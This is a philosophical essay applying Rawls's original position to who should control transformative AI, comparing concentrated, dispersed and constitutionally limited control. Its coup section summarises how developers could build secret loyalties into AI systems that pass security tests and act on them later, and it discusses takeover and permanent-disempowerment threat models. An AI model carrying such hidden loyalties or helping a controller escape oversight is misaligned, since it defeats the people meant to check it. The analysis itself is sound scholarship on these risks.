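Rawls gives examples of intolerable institutions but no definition. The examples suggest that a person's position is unacceptable if they lose their basic liberties, the means to live by their convictions, or the social bases of their self-respect. How long the loss lasts also matters. Rawls distinguishes the sacrifices people make in an emergency from lower prospects "over the whole course of our life". Rawls doesn't state it in this form, but a reasonable test is whether someone loses one of these things and has no way to get it back. By this test, a serf's position is unacceptable, but the position of people whose party loses an election is not, because they can try again.

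The test also covers some losses that the victims might not notice. Rawls says the parties have a "highest-order interest" in how institutions shape all their other interests, and that they want to form their aims under free conditions. A controller could let everyone act on their beliefs but use AI to decide what those beliefs were. Lazar points out that search engines and social media feeds already shape much of what people know, and that AI assistants would also select and summarize information for people if they became the usual way of using the internet. A sole controller of all these systems could make freedom of conscience worth very little while leaving it legally intact.

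Such a controller might reply that everyone is happy. Rawls has an answer in his discussion of average utility, where he denies that the parties are "bare-persons", ready to count as good the satisfaction of whatever preferences they end up with. They have aims of their own to protect, even though the veil hides what these are. So the parties have to be able to accept the arrangement beforehand, and it isn't enough that people would be content after the controller had reshaped their preferences.

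Rawls allows a society to restrict equal liberty only if this is essential for creating conditions in which everyone can later enjoy it. A defender of A could use this exception to propose that a small group control AI only until it has ended poverty or made the technology safe. But under A nobody can make the group hand back control, and even a well-meaning group would have a reason to keep it, since giving it up means losing the power to correct later mistakes.

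### Ruling without other people's help

Even the harshest rulers have depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders. In August 1991, elite troops in Moscow refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days of starting.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Heads of government or military commanders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that pass every security test and act on those loyalties only after an army has adopted them. A few people could also keep for themselves the AI that is best at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and attacking computer networks.

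Much AI safety research aims to build systems that reliably do what their operators want. Success would prevent many accidents, but it would also give a ruler soldiers and officials who never refuse an order. A constitution could forbid the ruler to use these systems against citizens, but perfectly obedient systems would not help to enforce it. Developers could instead train the systems to refuse unlawful orders. That would be valuable if several bodies had to agree before anyone could change the training, but under A the controller could train the refusals away.

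The controllers under A don't need a coup to get control of AI, because they already have it. For them, the danger is that control of AI becomes control of everything else. This could happen gradually and with everyone's cooperation:

1. Companies, ministries and armies adopt the controller's systems because they are cheaper and better than people.
2. The people who used to do the work leave, and after some years few others know how to do it.
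3. Strikes and refusals no longer stop anything important.
4. The controller can now cut off, watch or punish anyone, and nobody who objects has the means to prevent it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a similar sequence, in which people hand over authority, lose real influence and finally lose any realistic way of regaining it. They stress that delegation alone does not lead to the last stage, because people may keep the right to make the final decisions, alternatives to the system they use, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. The safeguards and rival bodies in B (dispersed control with safeguards) are meant to preserve roughly these protections, whereas A guarantees none of them.

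### Whether such rule could last

Dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died, lost a war, or faced a coup or a revolt. Most of these endings depend on people the ruler can't do without or can't watch. Machines could reduce the number of people the ruler needs, and automated surveillance could reduce the number who go unwatched. Lazar notes that watching a population by hand takes a great deal of labour and money, while automated surveillance takes little of either. If one group controlled the AI systems worldwide, there would be no foreign power to defeat it. A sole ruler would still die, but could name a successor or instruct the machines to keep enforcing the same policies.

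Rawls calls an equilibrium stable if a disturbance sets off forces within the system that restore it. In a just society, the main such force is the citizens' sense of justice, which leads them to reform institutions that have gone wrong. People living under A might have just as strong a sense of justice but be unable to act on it. The forces that corrected disturbances would then work in favour of the ruler.

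Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as lastingly losing meaningful influence over civilization's future, along with any realistic way to regain it. They say this could happen even if people survived and prospered. Their definition is about humanity as a whole. Under A, a few people would keep their influence, but everyone else's position would fit the definition.

The argument from the original position doesn't depend on a tyranny lasting forever. The parties are choosing the terms on which people will live their whole lives, so a tyranny that collapsed after eighty years would still be unacceptable to most of those born near its beginning. It is much more plausible that AI could help a regime last that long than that it could make one permanent.

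### What people have seen so far

Lazar's examples of power exercised through AI are mostly real. American immigration agents have used mass surveillance and data analysis to find undocumented migrants. The owner of a social network can order a change to its feed that affects what hundreds of millions of people read. A lender can automatically disable a borrower's car after a missed payment, which makes the penalty far more certain than when someone had to come and collect the debt. In each case, AI and related technologies let fewer people affect more lives.

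In none of these cases did a ruler govern without human soldiers and officials. The lender and the owner of the social network are subject to courts, and the immigration agents work for an elected government. Secret loyalties that survive every test, armies made up of machines and regimes that nobody can overthrow are projections. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step in such a sequence is not evidence for the whole sequence, and that many scenarios depend on abilities AI has not yet shown.

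Whether a controller would need human soldiers depends on what one means by transformative AI. If machines can do nearly all human work, they can presumably do most of the work of soldiers and tax collectors. But AI could change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did and still be bad at holding a city. A controller would then need human troops, who could refuse orders. The parties know only that either kind of AI is possible. That seems enough to meet Rawls's third condition, which requires only that the rejected options may lead to institutions the parties would find intolerable.

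### A controller who treats everyone well

Suppose instead that the controller is generous, leaves people's beliefs alone and never punishes a critic. This is A's good case in the table, worth 1,000 units, but some philosophers would still object to it.

Philip Pettit revived the republican idea that freedom means not having a master. In his account, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the person interfering can do it at will, without having to take account of the other's interests as the other sees them. Someone who has this power dominates the other even if they never use it, just as a rider still controls a horse they allow to go wherever it likes.

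Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this idea to a superintelligent machine that cares about people. He argues that people would be like pets with a kind owner. Sparrow is writing about AI that nobody controls, but his argument depends on how much power the master has, not on whether the master is a machine. He says that a benevolent dictator "is still a dictator". So the argument should apply equally to a person whose AI obeys every order.

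Pettit offers two tests for domination. The first is whether people can effectively contest a decision that goes against their interests. Sparrow adds that the final check on any government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it. The controller in A's good case may listen to every complaint, but nobody can make the controller act on one. The second, the "eyeball test", is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Someone whose house, medicine and safety all depend on one person's goodwill has a strong reason to flatter. Sparrow thinks many women and employees already know what it is like to spend their time guessing a powerful person's mood.

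Lazar reaches a similar but weaker conclusion. He argues that power over other people raises objections from individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, whatever the power is for. Answering them fully requires that the right people use the power, by proper procedures and for good ends. His example is COVID-19 contact-tracing software. Google and Apple decided that it would store information in a decentralized way, which protected privacy but made it less useful to human contact tracers. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

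Unlike Sparrow, Lazar allows that enough good might override these objections, though it would not resolve them. This matters because the third condition requires outcomes that people could hardly accept, and a drawback that a large benefit can outweigh does not meet that standard.

Rawls's parties want primary goods for the people they represent, not the prevention of domination for its own sake. One of these goods is the social bases of self-respect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that citizens can't have self-respect in Rawls's sense if they are subservient to someone else's will. Rawls says people find it hard to believe their plans are worth pursuing unless others respect them, so even a controller who was kind to everyone could undermine their self-respect by not regarding them as equals.

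If this loss is serious enough to fail the test, A has no acceptable outcome. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024), a reply to Sparrow, explains why that would matter. People board a plane because it will probably arrive safely, so they need some idea of the odds of a crash. But if the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they could refuse to board without knowing any odds. Likewise, if life under a kind controller were already unacceptable, the parties would not need to estimate the chance of getting one.

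### Whether people could accept it anyway

Luck thinks Sparrow's conclusion is too strong. He imagines a future in which people, corrupted by luxury, decide to destroy every alien civilization that might threaten their way of life. A friendly AI that can't act against human interests doesn't stop them, while one that can does. The second future is better, even though the AI dominates people in it. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to interfere when it is right to do so.

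Luck compares this with raising children. The philosopher Anca Gheaus has argued that parents should have as little arbitrary power over their children as possible, but should keep some, because removing all of it would deprive the children of care and intimacy. Luck accepts that adults are not children, but uses the comparison to argue that domination is sometimes permissible.

This is a good reply to Sparrow, but it offers little support for a human controller. Luck's ideal dominator is reliably good and far wiser than the people it dominates, and Luck is not confident that even a friendly superintelligence would qualify. A person with obedient AI might get excellent advice but would still decide which advice to follow.

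A more ordinary defence is that people already accept domination in exchange for a better life. Millions have moved to the rich monarchies of the Persian Gulf for work, knowing they would have no vote there. Someone with a sick child might gladly live under an absolute ruler who could cure her. These examples show that people can value other things above political freedom, but not that they would give up every means of escape. Most migrants hope to go home eventually, and nobody could emigrate from a regime that covered the world.

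Rawls says a later generation could complain about the choice of equal liberty only if some other principle offered prospects so attractive that their parents must have overlooked their interests. He thought no alternative was that attractive, but A might be if its good case included a cure for most diseases.

A long, rich and safe life under a kind controller does not seem unacceptable in the way that slavery under a cruel one does. It would involve a serious loss, and some people would refuse it no matter what it offered. But many would accept it knowing what they were giving up.

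### What each side has to show

This concession doesn't rescue A, because the third condition requires only that some of A's possible outcomes be unacceptable. Opponents of A can grant that life under a kind controller would be good, but they have to show that a cruel or indifferent one is a real possibility and that people could not then reverse the arrangement.

Defenders of A have to rule this out, which is hard to do without changing the option. If a court or a rival could stop a cruel controller, control would no longer be concentrated, and the arrangement would be closer to B or D (concentrated ownership under constitutional limits and an income floor). If the AI would refuse cruel orders and the controller could not change this, the controller would not fully control it. Whoever decided what the AI must refuse would have the final say, and any mistakes they made might be permanent.

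The remaining option is to rely on the controller's character, but that is a particular fact the parties can't know, and a controller eventually has successors. If each controller independently had a 90 percent chance of being good, the chance that the first seven were all good would be about 48 percent. At 99 percent, the chance that all were good would fall below half with the 69th controller. Real successions would not be independent, since a good controller would presumably choose an heir carefully. Longer lives would also make successions rarer. Still, the parties don't know which generation they belong to, so a good first controller is not enough for them.

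The stronger claim, that domination is unacceptable even when the master is kind, would matter more for D. D is acceptable as long as its limits hold if only bad treatment counts, but under the stronger claim it may be unacceptable just because the owner could break those limits, even if the owner never tries. A test this strict could also rule out B, because the bodies that share control might combine against everyone else. The third condition would then give the parties no reason to choose B, since no acceptable option would be left. Pettit's own view is less strict. He treats domination as a matter of degree, so an owner who could break the limits only with the help of many unwilling people dominates others much less than one who could do it alone.

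### Keeping the agreement in good faith

The parties must also be able to keep their agreement if it turns out badly for them. Consider someone who ends up with 5 units under A. She has lost her political rights, a machine reads her letters, and her children will live the same way. She is supposed to affirm the expected-wealth principle willingly because A had the highest average when the parties chose it. Rawls says of such agreements, "Compacts of this sort exceed the capacity of human nature."

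She would probably obey anyway, because resistance would be useless, so her obedience would be no evidence that she accepts the principle. Rawls requires the parties to make a promise they can carry out willingly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that for him a society held together by force is not stable in the right way. A defender of A therefore can't dismiss the strains of commitment by arguing that people who can't break an agreement will keep it.

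Someone with 1,000 units under a kind controller would find the agreement much easier to keep. Rawls thinks people tend to support institutions that are good for them, and this person might be grateful. But the parties have to make one promise that covers both cases. They can't agree in good faith to accept concentrated control only if the controller turns out to be kind, because they couldn't enforce that condition under A.

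B has strains too. A woman dying of a disease that faster research would have cured may find it very hard to affirm the safeguards that slowed the research. But unlike the person with 5 units under A, she is still a free citizen. She can campaign for lighter rules on medical research, and decision-makers have to answer to others if they ignore her.

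## When dispersed control could also end in catastrophe

Dispersed control protects people from a tyrant, but it might not protect them from one another. If very capable AI can help someone design a weapon that kills everyone, and millions of people are free to use that AI as they like, a single person who wants to kill everyone could do so. This is the bad case under option C (dispersed control without safeguards), and in the table it leaves people with 0 units, compared with 5 in the bad case under option A (concentrated control without guarantees). A party who follows maximin and has only these two options must therefore choose A.

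### Choosing between A and C

The expected-wealth principle also leads to choosing A, by a wide margin. Even if C were certain to go well, it would be worth only 300, and A would have the higher average as long as the chance of a generous controller was above about 30 percent.

But maximin gives A rather weak support by Rawls's own standards, because a minimum of 5 is not satisfactory and A's worst outcome is as unacceptable as C's. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter make a similar point about climate policy in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (2024). Rawls compares an option whose worst outcome is tolerable with one whose worst outcome is not. They think his reasoning does not carry over to a problem whose remedies may also cause catastrophes.

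It is also debatable whether 5 is better than 0. The 0 describes people who die in the catastrophe, and the 5 describes people who live on under a controller who neglects or oppresses them. Most people would probably choose to live, at least while they had some hope of change. But a controller who enjoyed cruelty could use AI to make lives worse than death, and perhaps to prolong them. If the parties count that as A's worst outcome, maximin favours C.

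### Existential risk and the right to vote

In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons argue from within Rawls's theory that the risk of existential catastrophe could justify sharing power less equally. They write about democracy and mention AI only as one example of a danger that is hard to understand.

They define an existential catastrophe as one that permanently destroys humanity's ability to develop and exercise Rawls's two moral powers, which are a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good. Extinction would destroy both, and so would a system of universal oppression from which people could never recover.

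Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The parties would care a great deal about existential risk.
2. Democracies have faults that make them bad at reducing it.
3. Some liberal system without equal votes might do better, and nobody can tell which system is best without trying several.
4. The parties therefore have reason not to make equal political liberty a requirement of justice.

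The parties don't know which generation they belong to, so they must choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. The first premise follows, because no generation would want its predecessors to have neglected a threat to its existence. Porter and Gibbons add that the parties would care about such a threat even if they thought only of their own generation. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the total risk over the next century at about one in six, and they think a risk anywhere near that size would worry anyone.

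The argument for the second premise draws on research in political science. Voters have little reason to study policy, because a single vote hardly ever changes the result, and they suffer almost no personal harm from holding irrational political beliefs. Politicians who want to win the next election prefer policies whose benefits arrive before it. Existential risks are mostly remote, technical and individually improbable, so a system with these incentives is poorly suited to handling them.

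The third premise is the most modest. Porter and Gibbons imagine a man called Forrest who has to bet on several horse races without time to look at all the horses. He sees one colt hobble by with three legs in casts. Unless he has some reason to think the other horses are in even worse condition, he should doubt that this colt will win every race. Porter and Gibbons accept that today's democracies do better than today's dictatorships, but they argue that people have tried only a small fraction of the possible systems. An untried system might give more weight to informed voters or choose legislators by lot.

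Porter and Gibbons call their alternative political experimentalism. It keeps everything in Rawls's two principles except equal political liberty, so people would still have freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity. They say the parties have a significant reason to adopt it, though perhaps not a conclusive one. In particular, they set aside Rawls's argument that citizens need equal political liberty for their self-respect.

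Porter and Gibbons also answer two objections from Rawls's theory. One is that people with less political power might find their position too hard to accept, which would violate Rawls's limit on the strains of commitment. They reply that this limit excludes only positions that fail to secure people's fundamental interests, and that their proposal is meant to secure those interests, starting with survival.

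The other objection is that the parties could leave existential risk to the constitutional convention, whose delegates might create a court or an agency to look after the long term. Porter and Gibbons reply that the delegates have much less freedom than the parties, because they must work within the principles already chosen. Existing constitutions vary widely, yet most democracies do next to nothing about existential risk.

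This argument gives A less support than it might seem to. Porter and Gibbons explicitly exclude autocratic and arbitrary government, and nothing under A protects the liberties they want to keep. Their argument is more about who should share control than how many should. For example, unelected experts could hold one of the vetoes under option B (dispersed control with safeguards).

Their definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent oppression, which also makes the argument harder to complete. A party who wants to reduce existential risk has to consider the risk of oppression as well as extinction. Votes may be a poor defence against an engineered disease, but they are one of the main ways people get rid of bad rulers. A society that took votes away could still protect freedom of conscience in law, but people would have to rely on their rulers to respect it. That would be especially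 risky if the rulers had machines that could replace soldiers and officials.

Experiments also have to be reversible. A country that chooses its legislators by lot can go back to elections if the results are bad, but people who try sole control of transformative AI may be unable to end the trial. Porter and Gibbons leave open how gradually a society should experiment, which may be the most important detail for AI.

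Their reply about the strains of commitment also works only while people's fundamental interests are secure, and in A's bad case they are not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes Catriona McKinnon's related argument about climate change. She holds that people should not impose on later generations conditions that they could not agree to themselves and that would make justice impossible. By that standard, the parties should reject both A and C.

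### Whether secure power improves people

How bad A is likely to be depends largely on how people use power that nobody can take from them. Two writers debated this online in 2026. Both thought it would be better not to build superintelligent AI, or to build AI with good values of its own, but they disagreed about whether AI that simply obeyed would be worse with a few masters or with a great many.

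The defender of concentration argued that most people wish others more good than harm, and that rulers have done terrible things mainly out of greed, fear or ignorance. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have vast wealth, excellent advice and nothing to fear. Making everyone else rich would cost such a ruler almost nothing. An ordinary person in this position would probably become kinder and wiser over decades or centuries of safety. The defender guessed that the people most likely to gain control had a 1 to 10 percent chance of producing a truly horrible future, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain.

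The opponent replied that subjects have usually fared worse when the ruler had more power over them. Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so his character alone can't explain what he did. The defender attributed his cruelty to the profits from rubber, which a ruler with superintelligent machines would not need. But people a ruler does not need can be in danger too, as Native Americans were when the United States wanted their land. The opponent also expected rulers to demand AI that agreed with them, as they have always preferred advisers who do.

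No ruler has ever been completely secure, so history can't settle this. Frightened people often behave worse, and some rulers would plausibly have been kinder if they had felt safer. But many people who are physically safe still worry constantly about their status, and a ruler who worried about it could force everyone to admire him. The defender also accepted that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, and a sole controller would presumably have just won such a competition.

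A party who follows maximin has a further reason to reject the defender's argument. The ruler is supposed to improve because nobody can threaten or remove him, but this also leaves people with no remedy if he does not.

Even on the defender's own figures, A meets Rawls's third condition, since a 1 to 10 percent risk is surely a real possibility. Someone who goes by expected wealth would still strongly prefer A, which averages 900.5 units at a 10 percent risk and about 990 at 1 percent, far more than B could ever give. The difference between 1 and 10 percent matters more to someone for whom extra wealth quickly loses its value. A person with the utility formula −1/*x* prefers A to B only if the chance of a good case is above about 98 percent, so they would choose A at the lower risk estimate and B at the higher one.

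The two writers also disagreed about how dangerous wide access would be. The opponent of concentration expected defences to improve along with weapons. One person's AI might cure a virus that another person's AI had designed, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. The defender of concentration answered that defences would have to work against every kind of weapon, including kinds nobody has thought of yet. Catching every attacker in advance might require surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would have the concentrated power people were trying to avoid.

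The defender seems to have the stronger argument here, because a single failure could be irreversible. The opponent's examples also rely partly on governments having stronger AI than private individuals do, which already departs from C. But this is an argument against letting everyone use the most dangerous systems freely, and it does not follow that one person should control them.

### How many people should have power

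Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* offers an actual number. The aim is to find how many people should hold power after an explosion in machine intelligence if the future is to be as good as possible. The model has four types of powerholder:

- **Bodhisattvas** want to fill as much of the universe as they can with flourishing societies, which the model assumes is the right goal.
- **Rivals** want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched.
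- **Easygoers** want a good life in this part of the universe and care little about distant galaxies.
- **Destroyers** would ruin everything if they could.

Suppose first that there are no destroyers, and that the powerholders buy resources in space at an auction. The easygoers bid for nearby galaxies, so the distant ones are cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide them. With *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future has a fraction *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value. A very small group probably contains no bodhisattva, so each new member adds a chance of including one. Once the group is large enough to contain some bodhisattvas or rivals, adding people no longer raises the average fraction.

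Forethought sees other benefits in having more powerholders. A large group can jointly pay for things that each member values only a little, and powerful people may think more clearly if they have equals who disagree with them. Overall, Forethought puts the best number of powerholders at about 10,000 to 1 million, assuming they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do.

Destroyers change the result because the model assumes that one is enough to reduce the value of the future to zero. Forethought's admittedly wild guess is that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers. The best number then falls to about 10,000.

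Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, 1 in 10,000 is a rival and 1 in a million is a destroyer. The first two rates come from Forethought's example, and the third is from the middle of the range it gives for destroyers.

| Powerholders | Expected share of possible value, ignoring destroyers | Chance of no destroyer | Expected share if one destroyer is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | almost 100% | 0.01% |
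| 100 | 1% | 99.99% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 99% | 43% |
| 1 million | 50% | 37% | 18% |
| 100 million | 50% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely that one actor could do so much damage, and warns that the results depend heavily on guesses. It also suspects that the true optimum is higher than these models' estimates, partly because the models leave out that concentrated power is unfair and that power grabs tend to put bad people in charge.

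The model counts strongly against a single controller, but it measures the expected value of the whole future, not the worst position that anyone might occupy. In a world of eight billion people with 10,000 powerholders, only 1 person in 800,000 has any power. Rawls's parties would first want to know how everyone else lives, which the model includes only so far as the powerholders care about them.

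Under maximin, no number of powerholders in this model is better than any other. Even a sole powerholder might be a destroyer, so the worst outcome is zero whether one person has power or a billion do.

The destroyer rates are still useful for judging C. If all eight billion people had AI that could destroy the world, then even at the lowest rate, 1 in 100 million, about 80 of them would want to use it that way. C's safety would then depend almost entirely on whether one person could actually destroy the world.

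### Which disasters count

The same difficulty arises for B if the parties consider every disaster they can imagine. Suppose B's safeguards fail and somebody kills everyone. B's worst outcome is then 0, while A's is still 5. A party who followed maximin strictly would have to choose A over B because of this possibility, however unlikely.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to avoid such results when he adapted Rawls's reasoning to environmental policy in 2006. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he kept the three conditions for using maximin and added a fourth, that the outcomes considered must be "realistic". His principle therefore requires precautions only against credible threats.

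But the parties are also supposed to lack reliable probabilities, so they need some other way to decide what is realistic. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, proposes a two-step test. First, a threat must have some minimum of evidence behind it. The size of the possible harm matters only if the threat passes this first step, and the greater the harm, the less further evidence people need before they take precautions. Hopster's example of a threat that fails the first step is the fear that 5G phone networks will ruin people's health. This fear has no credible scientific basis, so the severity of the feared harm doesn't matter.

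The bad case under A passes the first step fairly easily, because people have often abused unchecked power. The bad case under C is less certain, because no weapon has ever allowed one person to kill everyone. But some people have tried to kill as many others as they could, and it is a reasonable scientific question whether AI could give such people much deadlier weapons. With stakes this high, that is probably enough for C's bad case to pass the first step too, so both options have realistic outcomes that no one could accept.

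The philosopher Neil Manson raised an objection that also applies to B. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain it by comparison with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because of what they might lose if they did not. Critics answer that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason. Similarly, Manson points out that if the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies a precaution, the possibility that the precaution itself might lead to catastrophe counts against it. The comparison is also awkward for Rawls, because Bernard Williams's essay *Rawls and Pascal's wager*, in *Moral Luck* (1981), had already likened Rawls's argument for the two principles to Pascal's.

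Gardiner's restriction answers Manson's objection when the feared side effect is as fanciful as a god who punishes believers, but some dangers of B are less fanciful. An agency with the power to inspect every large computer could use what it learned to take control, which would turn B into A. Slower research might also leave people without a vaccine when they needed one. Hopster endorses the rule that a cure must not be worse than the disease, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equally great. Both points seem right, but the parties can't use them without comparing how likely the dangers are.

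Rawls's first condition therefore can't hold completely, because the parties need at least a rough idea of how much safer B is. Suppose B's safeguards work in 98 percent of its bad cases. At even odds, the chance of an outcome below 50 is then 1 percent under B and 50 percent under both A and C. That is an excellent reason to choose B, but it is no longer strictly a maximin argument. Keeping the argument in its original form requires showing that the safeguards make catastrophe too improbable to be a realistic outcome.

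### What the safeguards would have to do

C becomes B only if no single holder can cause an unacceptable outcome and the people who prevent such an outcome can't use their position to take over.

The risk of catastrophe under dispersed control depends heavily on whether the holders of power can act alone or can only block one another. Suppose five bodies share control, and each has a 10 percent chance of wanting to use it for something terrible. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that at least one does so is about 41 percent. If all five have to agree, the chance is 1 in 100,000. The second figure is far too low for real bodies, which would not be independent, since allies might plot together and one government's fears could spread to the others. Still, this kind of disaster becomes more likely as more people gain the power to act alone, and less likely as more people gain a veto.

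Vetoes are also risky, because one body could block an urgent defence against an attack. B would probably need a quick emergency procedure, with strict limits to stop anyone from using an emergency to take power permanently.

Ordinary people could still have access to AI. AI companies already let most people who can pay use their leading models, within restrictions the companies choose. B could keep this arrangement but require several independent bodies to agree on the restrictions. The most dangerous systems would have to run on computers where those bodies could enforce the rules, since nobody can recall a system after people have made their own copies.

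The safeguards would also have to be far more reliable than most law enforcement. If they stopped 99.9 percent of attempts to build a weapon that could kill everyone, and people made 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63 percent. Besides better detection, B would need to make attempts rare, for instance by controlling the materials, and to limit the damage when one succeeded, for instance with vaccines and protected shelters. It would have to maintain these measures as the technology improved and attacks became cheaper.

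Surveillance is the hardest part, because a single inspectorate that sees everything is itself a danger, while several with limited access might miss an attack. One idea is to divide the work among rival bodies and use encryption to check whether a computer is running something forbidden without reading everything else on it. Nobody seems to have worked this out in enough detail to show that it would be reliable.

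In the table, the safeguards reduce people's wealth by 100 units in the good case and increase it by 60 in the bad one. A party who maximizes expected wealth and must choose between B and C would therefore refuse the safeguards unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded 62.5 percent. Few people would run such a risk with everyone's lives. Maximizing expected wealth allows it because everyone's death then counts as no worse than the loss of 300 units of wealth.

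If no set of safeguards could do all this, B would not be available, and the parties would choose among A, C and option D (concentrated ownership under constitutional limits and an income floor). Maximin would then favour D if its limits were sure to hold. If they might fail, maximin would rank D and A equally, but the parties would still have good reason to prefer D, because it would give them some chance of a tolerable bad case.

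## Dispersed control against maximum expected wealth

If safeguards of this kind can work, option B (dispersed control with safeguards) is available. A party who follows the expected-wealth principle would still prefer option A (concentrated control without guarantees), or option D (concentrated ownership under constitutional limits and an income floor) if A is ruled out. The parties would have to compare B with A and D separately.

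### B against A

Rawls ranks the basic liberties above economic gains, so extra wealth can't count in A's favour while A leaves everyone's liberties dependent on the controller's goodwill. If A's good case rose from 1,000 units to a million, its average at even odds would rise from 502.5 to about 500,000. This increase would make A far more attractive under the expected-wealth principle but would not improve its standing under the priority of liberty.

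Rawls regards the parties as trustees for free and equal citizens. He argues that trustees may not gamble with the liberties of the people they represent, even for the chance to give those people more means to pursue their ends.

He allows this ranking to be tested by looking for counterexamples. The cures that B would delay might provide one, since a dying person may well risk lifelong subjection to get treatment sooner. That makes this a harder case than religious persecution. But she would also be accepting the risk for everyone else, including people who could easily wait.

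Liberties aren't perfectly safe under B either. It seems better to apply the priority of liberty to what institutions protect than to every reduction in risk. If any reduction in risk outweighed any amount of wealth, the parties would have to give up all growth to lower the chance of tyranny from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, which would be absurd. Several bodies have the power to defend people's liberties under B, whereas nobody does under A.

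A defender of expected wealth could reply that only extreme concentration threatens liberty, though nobody appears to have made this reply in print about AI. Citizens of many free countries have kept their votes, churches and newspapers alongside enormous companies and very rich industrialists. The parties could therefore forbid sole, unlimited control and otherwise choose whatever makes people richest on average.

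This is a good reply, but accepting it means giving up A. An expected-wealth principle that puts basic liberties first is a mixed conception, and under it the best option in the table is D. The reply also relies on countries where courts, unions and rival firms did not depend on the industrialist. The main uncertainty about D is whether they could stay independent of an owner of transformative AI.

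### B against D

As long as D's limits hold, its minimum of 55 is acceptable too, so maximin no longer gives the parties much reason to choose B. They have to turn to publicity, reciprocity and stability, the grounds Rawls uses against a mixed conception. He admits that his result against that conception is "less clear and decisive" than the one against average utility.

But besides a floor and a bill of rights, Rawls's mixed conception guarantees the fair value of the political liberties, which means citizens have a roughly equal chance to influence politics and hold office, however rich or poor they are. He requires this only for the political liberties, partly because groups without political influence are likely to lose their other rights as well. The constitution under D forbids the owner to use AI against citizens, but to guarantee fair value it would also have to stop the owner from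 having far more political influence than anyone else.

Rawls suggests public funding of elections, limits on campaign contributions and more even access to the media. These measures could restrain an owner who wanted to buy elections, but they would do less to restrain one on whom the whole economy depended. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, describes how this kind of influence already works. Countries that compete for mobile capital find it hard to set the tax rates their citizens prefer, and politicians in poor regions offer subsidies to companies that promise jobs. Companies can have this influence without bribing anyone, because some decisions would do too much economic damage for governments to consider. A government under D that wanted to raise the income floor would have to ask whether the owner would delay a new system or move it abroad in response.

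Rawls also cites John Stuart Mill's view that political power rests on educated intelligence, property and the ability to combine with others. Poor people have often had at least the last of these. An owner of transformative AI could have all three, since the systems could do the work of thousands of analysts and organizers. Citizens could still combine, and AI assistants would help them, but under D the owner would supply those assistants.

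If D can't secure the fair value of the political liberties, it violates Rawls's first principle, so the priority of liberty counts against D as well as A. This is probably the best argument for B over D, because it applies even if the owner never breaks a law.

The argument isn't conclusive. O'Neill (2022), in *Social Justice and Economic Systems*, notes that he has questioned whether capitalist welfare states must fail to secure fair value, and that the philosopher Schemmel thinks a Nordic welfare state could succeed. But the Nordic countries have many large employers and strong unions, while D has one owner who may not need workers. The directors of the bodies that share control under B would also have more influence than ordinary citizens, but they would often disagree, and a government could turn to one body when another refused to cooperate.

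### What the owner owes people who no longer work

Rawls's argument from reciprocity starts from equal shares. He thinks people may have more than an equal share as long as their gains don't come at the expense of those who have less. A mixed conception allows gains at their expense as long as everyone stays above the floor. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wages fall because more people are looking for work, and owners and middle-class consumers may benefit while the workers only lose.

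This argument is harder to use when machines do most of the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the difference principle governs what people receive for doing their part in production. If hardly anyone's labour is needed, the machines' owner could say that other people contribute nothing and that their income is charity.

Furendal suggests treating the data that AI models learned from as a commons that companies have enclosed. This data includes text, pictures and music that people had made over generations, and records of how people behave. Programmers, for instance, had answered one another's questions on the website Stack Overflow since 2008. When the site sold AI developers access to these answers, users complained, and the company pointed to its terms of service. In the 1790s Thomas Paine made a similar argument about land and proposed compensating everyone with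 a grant at the age of 21.

A sceptic can object that copying a web page leaves it there for others to copy, so an AI company resembles a power station that lets the stream flow on. Furendal replies that extracting value from the commons will never be so cheap again, partly because AI-generated text is filling the internet and putting human writers out of work. But he accepts that this supports compensation and not necessarily a change of ownership. The argument would therefore make D's income floor a matter of right, without giving the parties a reason to prefer B.

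### Whether the difference principle favours D

The difference principle could count in favour of concentrated control. It permits unequal powers and offices, as well as unequal incomes, provided that the least advantaged have the best prospects they could have. In the table, the least advantaged are the people without control. If their prospects are the average of the good and bad cases, they have 277.5 units under D and 130 under B. So as long as the limits hold, they are better off under D, where one owner has most of the power.

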